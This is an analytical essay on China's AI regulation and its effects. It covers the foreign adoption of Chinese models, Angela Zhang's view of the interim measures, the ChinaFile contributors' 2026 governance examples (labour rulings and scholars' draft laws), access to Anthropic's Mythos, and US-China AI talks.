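Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, had a different reason for doubting China's strength. In June 2023, Costigan interviewed him for ChinaFile under the title *The U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*. Ding distinguished a country's ability to invent things from its ability to spread them through the economy, which he called diffusion. In the late 19th century, for example, the best American students went to Germany to study, but American industry was better at putting new methods to use. He thought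 China was weak at diffusion, partly because its universities and companies rarely wrote AI papers together. He didn't mention censorship or the AI rules.

Ding also doubted that China led even in invention, and DeepSeek has made that part of his argument less convincing. His main point still holds, because a model's ranking doesn't show how many Chinese factories and hospitals use it. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding later listed regulatory obstacles and China's limited use of earlier information technologies among the reasons for slow adoption. SCCEI's *China's Innovative Capacity Is Underestimated* describes a very different view from participants at a Stanford conference, who were concerned that the usual ways of assessing China often rate its capacity to innovate too low.

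In *Is China About to Produce the Next 'Sputnik Moment'?* (June 2025), Goldkorn asked several specialists which Chinese technology would shock Americans next. They discussed AI mainly in terms of chips and electricity. One pointed to a Huawei cluster of AI chips that matched or beat Nvidia's best product but used more power. Another thought small nuclear reactors might power the data centres. A third called the American surprise over DeepSeek an "attention failure", because the company had published its methods and its models' weights.

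Contributors to the Conversation mostly treated regulation as an advantage when they mentioned it. One credited friendlier rules, among other things, for the spread of driverless taxis in China, and another mentioned faster approval of reactors. No contributor raised censorship as an obstacle to AI. Goldkorn had not asked about it, but two years earlier it would have been an obvious point to raise.

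### Who uses them

Ma's main claim is about users abroad. The figures in the feature come mostly from 2025 and measure quite different things.

| Source | Finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.AI were consistently in the top ten by usage in the second half of 2025 | Use outside the marketplace |
| a16z, an American venture capital firm | 22 of the 50 generative AI apps with the most monthly users were Chinese, and 19 of those had mainly foreign users | Which model runs inside each app |
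| Martin Casado, a partner at a16z | 80% of start-ups approaching the firm used a Chinese open model | Companies not seeking venture capital |
| Ramp, a financial services company | About 0.1% of American businesses subscribed to DeepSeek | Companies running downloaded copies |

Casado's 80% and Ramp's 0.1% are less contradictory than they look, because a start-up can download DeepSeek's model or rent it through Amazon's cloud service without subscribing to DeepSeek. Casado was also describing firms seeking investment from him, which are not typical American businesses. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Ma that some companies had tried DeepSeek and then switched to inexpensive, high-performing American models.

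Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology website VentureBeat, told Ma that censorship causes little concern because businesses want a chatbot to tell customers where their orders are, and few customers ask it about Taiwan. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that most people outside the United States cared little who had developed a product. Some of the Reddit users Ma quotes said they had no interest in Tiananmen and wanted a good, cheap product. Others replied that American companies restrict their chatbots too. Yaqiu Wang called that a false equivalence, because American restrictions are mostly about safety and open to public debate, while China's come from the state and allow no appeal.

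The governments that restricted DeepSeek did so mainly over data and national security. Several American agencies and states barred it from official devices, as did Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan. Germany asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German app stores, alleging illegal transfers of personal data to China. A company that downloads the model avoids much of this problem, because its data need not go to DeepSeek's servers.

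This supports a more modest version of Ma's headline. Many people adopted Chinese models despite the censorship, and cost, performance and openness seem to have mattered more to them. The usage figures can't measure how many others avoided the models because of the censorship.

Reports from 2026 suggest that adoption of Chinese models has continued. In *WeChat's OpenClaw Scales the Great Firewall; Silicon Valley Builds Off Kimi*, Colville describes American developers still building on them that spring. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, noted their growing use in parts of the developing world and an American plan to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to promote American models.

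### Zhang's case that the rules helped

In 2024, Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, disputed the idea that the rules hold the industry back. Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the interim measures signaled to investors, officials and judges that Beijing wanted the industry to grow. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little desire to restrain them. American limits on chip exports reduced that desire further.

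Zhang's main evidence is how much the measures softened between the April draft and the July text. She infers that supporters of AI development inside the government had gained the advantage, with the ministries for science and industry and the planning commission acting as a counterweight to the CAC. She also thinks the measures do little to protect the public, because they mostly repeat existing law. For example, they prohibit companies from infringing intellectual property when training a model but never define infringement.

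Zhang argues that Beijing is strict about speech and lenient about most other things. She acknowledges that the measures are mainly about content, and she describes the security assessment for services that can influence public opinion as a licensing requirement that no other country had. Her account fits the record of Chinese models since 2023 better than the view that the rules as a whole held them back.

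It is harder to show that the signal itself made a difference. DeepSeek is a poor test because a hedge fund had backed it since its founding in the summer of 2023, so it didn't depend on the outside investors Zhang expected the measures to reassure. She cautions that rules labelled "interim" are a weak commitment, and that lenient regulation could allow accidents later.

Chinese companies may have gained more directly from controls on their foreign competitors. According to Zhang, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group by February 2023 not to offer ChatGPT, and Apple later had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Batke and Edelson observe that replacing foreign platforms with domestic ones has long increased Chinese companies' profits as well as the state's control.

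Regulation hurt the technology industry before the chatbot boom, though mostly through the wider crackdown rather than content rules. Zhang notes that the crackdown cut the value of China's big technology companies by more than $1 trillion between 2020 and 2022. James Wang, an American venture capitalist, told Ma that morale was low in those years and that, until very recently, top Chinese entrepreneurs and researchers mostly preferred to move to the United States. Now, he said, many of the entrepreneurs he talks to want to build their companies in China.

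## Did contributors in 2026 find good ideas in Chinese AI law?

Three months after Ma's feature, ChinaFile's editors asked for examples of good AI lawmaking in China or the United States, and of tools that let citizens shape the technology. Six people answered in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), published on 12 June. Two found specific ideas in China. Lizzi C. Lee, who writes about the Chinese economy, chose rulings on workers whose employers had replaced them with AI. Emmie Hine, a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, chose draft laws written by Chinese academics. Another contributor thought other governments could learn from China's rules, and the remaining three wrote mainly about American companies or talks between Beijing and Washington.

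### Two rulings on workers replaced by AI

Lee pictures AI governance as a pyramid. Extreme dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons are at the tip, and privacy, copyright and liability are in the middle. The base is AI's effect on society, including jobs, inequality and mental health. Lee thinks the base may matter most in the long run, though governments have tried few concrete measures to address it.

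The better-known of the two rulings came from a court in Hangzhou and concerned a worker who supervised quality control for a large language model. After a system upgrade, his employer argued that AI could now do much of his work and offered him a lower-paid job. He refused, and the company dismissed him. The court found the dismissal illegal and ordered the company to pay compensation.

In a similar case in Beijing, a company told an arbitration commission that replacing a worker with AI was a "major change in objective circumstances". Chinese employment law lets a company end a contract when such a change makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The commission rejected the argument because the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not treat the result as an unforeseeable outside event.

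That reasoning could apply widely, since almost every company that adopts AI does so by choice. But Chinese rulings don't generally bind other courts, and Lee is cautious about generalizing from two cases. She writes that the message "seems to be" that companies can't fire people simply because AI is cheaper. Lawyers who advise Chinese companies told her that employers increasingly need to consider reassignment, retraining and extra compensation to show good faith.

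The protection comes from employment law, since the AI rules in force don't restrict layoffs, and it helps only people who already have a job. Lee worries most about entry-level office work, which often gives young people their first step into the middle class. A company could obey both rulings and still stop hiring graduates.

Some of the proposals Lee describes would go further. Legal scholars have suggested that companies assess the effect on employment before a major AI deployment, consult unions and provide retraining. The factory owner in Xiao's feature on automation moved his workers to other jobs without any such duty. Economists have proposed tying tax breaks for AI investment to protecting jobs, and prioritizing subsidies for firms that raise pay or teach workers to use AI.

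Lee thinks the Communist Party has its own reasons to listen. The gains from AI go first to the owners of capital and technology, while workers bear most of the burden of adjusting. That could hurt an economy that already produces more than its consumers buy, and job losses could threaten political stability. But Xi Jinping also wants rapid innovation, and Lee sees the conflict between these aims reaching the courts.

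### Three laws written by scholars

Groups of legal academics in China draft complete AI laws, hoping legislators will use them. The drafts have no legal force. Hine compares three, from the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and Nanjing University. A dash in the table means she describes no provision on that question.

| Question | CUPL | CASS | Nanjing |
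|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays when AI causes harm? | Suppliers of foundation models are fully liable alongside the firms that build on them, if they knew or should have known of misuse. Open-source models have exemptions | Providers bear the burden of proof. Developers are liable for specific failures, such as inadequate safety testing | Developers, providers, deployers and users each pay according to fault, control and contribution to the harm |
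| Can companies train on copyrighted works without permission? | Yes, if they obtained the works legally and the use does not unreasonably harm rights holders | Yes, for published works, but they must pay and let owners opt out. Open-source developers need not pay | — |
| What protects whistleblowers? | — | Companies must have a reporting system. Retaliation costs at least twelve months' wages | — |
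| What limits AI agents? | Agents must keep personal information local | Providers must let users withdraw permission and stop the agent. Users must exercise reasonable control | — |

CUPL's entries on copyright and agents come from recommendations it issued in 2025, a year after its draft. Agents are systems that act for a user, for example by making purchases.

The differences on liability could decide whether a victim recovers any money. Suppose a gang rents a company's language model to impersonate lenders, and a victim sues the company. Under CUPL's draft, the company could owe the full loss if it should have noticed the misuse. Under the CASS draft, the company would have to show that it was not responsible. Nanjing's draft would divide the loss, so if the gang has disappeared, the victim might collect only the company's share. The interim measures leave such questions open.

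The CASS draft is the only one of the three that Hine cites on all four questions, and it contains the most unusual ideas. Its copyright scheme is a statutory licence, under which the law grants permission and requires payment, so a developer needn't negotiate with every author. Its whistleblower rule covers broad concerns about safety and legality, while the European Union's AI Act protects people who report violations of the Act. The broader rule would help an engineer who sees a danger that no law yet forbids. Hine doesn't discuss how well this rule would work in a country where officials punish people for publicising sensitive information.

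Another contributor, the writer Afra Wang, toured Chinese AI labs in the spring of 2026, and her argument in *Mandate of AI* may explain why professors take up these questions. She argues that Chinese companies build the technology while the state decides what it is for, so questions about job losses and inequality belong to the government and the academic institutions it funds. The researchers she met mostly avoided such subjects, and several told her they wanted AI to replace them.

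### Whether the drafts become law

Hine cites the history of PIPL, the privacy law, as evidence that legislators listen to such scholars. In 2019 Zhang Xinbao, a professor at Renmin University, led the writing of an expert draft. Zhang then "participated in the entire legislative process", and the law the legislature adopted in 2021 is somewhat similar to the draft.

The precedent shows that a scholar can gain a role in lawmaking. It is weaker evidence that the draft itself changed the law, since Zhang's advice during the process may have mattered more, and the draft and the law may both have borrowed from Europe's data protection law. Hine also doesn't say how many expert drafts legislators have ignored.

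AI legislation has moved more slowly than PIPL, which took two years to go from Zhang's draft to adoption. DigiChina held a forum on an expert proposal for a Chinese AI law in August 2023, and nearly three years later Hine still called it uncertain whether any of the drafts would become official regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) had expected China to keep issuing targeted rules while preparing "a capstone national AI law". By the summer of 2026, China had issued targeted rules but not the general law. That July, a specialist named Abram told Sandvall, Pomortseva and Kämpe (2026) that China had essentially five major instruments, each aimed at particular risks or uses, and contrasted them with the EU's approach.

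Chinese policymakers may not be in a hurry to pass a comprehensive AI law, since they have less need for one if they prefer to add and revise rules one at a time. In Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance*, recorded in June 2026, Xue Lan, who chairs China's expert committee on AI governance, discussed the country's "modular, adaptive approach" as an alternative to a comprehensive law on the European model.

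Hine's more modest claim is easier to believe. She says the drafts will probably shape narrower regulations even if China never passes a general AI law. The Carnegie Endowment also found that scholars and think tanks contributed ideas to Chinese rulemaking, although the two institutions it singled out, a state telecommunications academy and an institute at Tsinghua University, are not among the three Hine discusses. Her three drafts differ on liability, so they are more useful as a list of options than as a forecast. If an unusual provision such as the penalty of twelve months' wages appeared in a binding rule, it would be better evidence of influence than a general resemblance.

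### Old internet policies applied to AI

One ChinaFile contributor argued that the contrast between Chinese regulation and American restraint is less complete than it looks, because both governments have treated AI much as they treated the internet. China has issued dozens of binding and non-binding documents on generative AI, while the United States has mostly relied on existing laws. In this contributor's account, China regulates the market and controls information, both for political repression and to address real social problems. The United States leaves most things to companies and lets lawsuits and existing agencies deal with the harm.

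The CAC's extension of its algorithm registry from recommendation software to chatbots supports the argument. The description of American policy as hands-off began to go out of date almost at once. On 12 June, the day the Conversation appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Officials were still using a law written for other purposes, however.

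The same contributor thought the world could learn from China even where other governments have different goals, because China may show which regulatory tools work. Judging that requires evidence about results. The number of registered chatbots shows that companies are registering them, but not that registration makes chatbots safer or that labels stop people from being fooled. Some tools may also be hard to copy, because the registry relies on app-store checks and the power to block foreign services. The contributor found the Chinese rules thoughtfully structured but thought most of them failed to anticipate the technology's effects beyond the near term. Those effects would include many of the social changes at the base of Lee's pyramid.

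ChinaFile had approached China's influence differently in March 2022, when it asked Graham Webster, Helen Toner and others whether China would set global technology standards. The European Commission had just published a standards strategy, a few months after Beijing released its own, and ChinaFile's introduction described the European strategy as partly an effort to push back against China. Technical standards let products from different makers work together, so governments compete to have their own companies' designs adopted. They don't have to compete in this way to learn from each other's regulations. A government can study Chinese labelling rules and copy the parts that work without adopting the socialist values.

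Beijing also wants formal support abroad. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Indonesia, became founding signatories of a Chinese AI governance initiative on 16 July 2026. The article calls this impressive but notes that few countries supported the treaty on weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Signing such an initiative does not mean a country has adopted China's domestic rules.

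### Who can use the strongest models

Two contributors were more concerned about power concentrating in a few American companies. Both wrote about Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said the model's cybersecurity risks made it too dangerous to release to the public, and instead gave selected organisations limited access so they could strengthen their defences.

Afra Wang noted that the latest expansion had added 150 organisations, but slowly and at great expense to users. She expected more such cases and thought the period when anyone could use the best models was ending. According to the last comment, probably by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a European research institute on China, Chinese officials had tried and failed to get access to Mythos. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until June for an invitation. Chinese security contractors admitted that they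 had no comparable tool, and one, 360, was trying to catch up by using AI to find software flaws.

Neither contributor thought citizens had much say. Wang doubted that the editors' question about giving people tools to shape AI was "meaningful to anyone right now". The example in the Conversation closest to such a tool is the Hangzhou worker's case against his employer.

Wang also wrote that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. In her own post, she wrote only that it "may be widening", and cited a rough estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States was about seven months ahead. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's best models trailed by "several months or more".

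Later figures don't show a widening gap, at least among models the public can use. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch's estimate and Raschka's may rest on different measures, so the gap did not necessarily shrink by four months. Raschka's comparison leaves out the models that worried Wang most, which companies keep private or share with only a select few.

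Her argument that Chinese labs depend on American ones can hold even if they are only slightly behind. She writes that Chinese labs take much of their vocabulary from Silicon Valley, began to concentrate on coding after Anthropic made it a priority, and to some degree train their models on the output of American ones. A company can be close behind a leader and still follow the leader's direction in these ways.

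### Talks between Beijing and Washington

Chris Li, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center with a doctorate in biological and biomedical sciences, argued in ChinaFile that the US and China might make progress on preventing biological weapons, since neither wants a terrorist group to build one with a chatbot's help. Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start talks on AI, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said would cover ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Li wrote that the two governments could begin with a limited agreement on safeguards in models, or on having manufacturers check synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

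Li took the objections to new talks seriously. The only earlier round of official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, produced little, and China sent a delegation led by diplomats instead of technical experts. Critics expect Beijing to use any new talks to complain about American export controls, and each side would struggle to verify that the other kept its promises. Li answered that the two countries had reached a narrow agreement before, in late 2024, when Xi and President Biden jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

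Li also thought Beijing had become more attentive to AI's dangers. MIRI, an American institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, collects statements by Chinese leaders that support this view in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Leaders can make such statements more easily than commitments, but negotiators can still quote them.

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, during a round of negotiations in the United States. Holding the dialogue there does little to address Li's complaint about Geneva, since trade officials are no more likely than diplomats to be AI safety experts. It also puts AI in the same negotiations as tariffs, which may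 make it easier for Beijing to bring up export controls.

Two days later, after Xi's state visit to the United States, China's state news agency Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two governments had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The announcement did not mention biological weapons or DNA screening.
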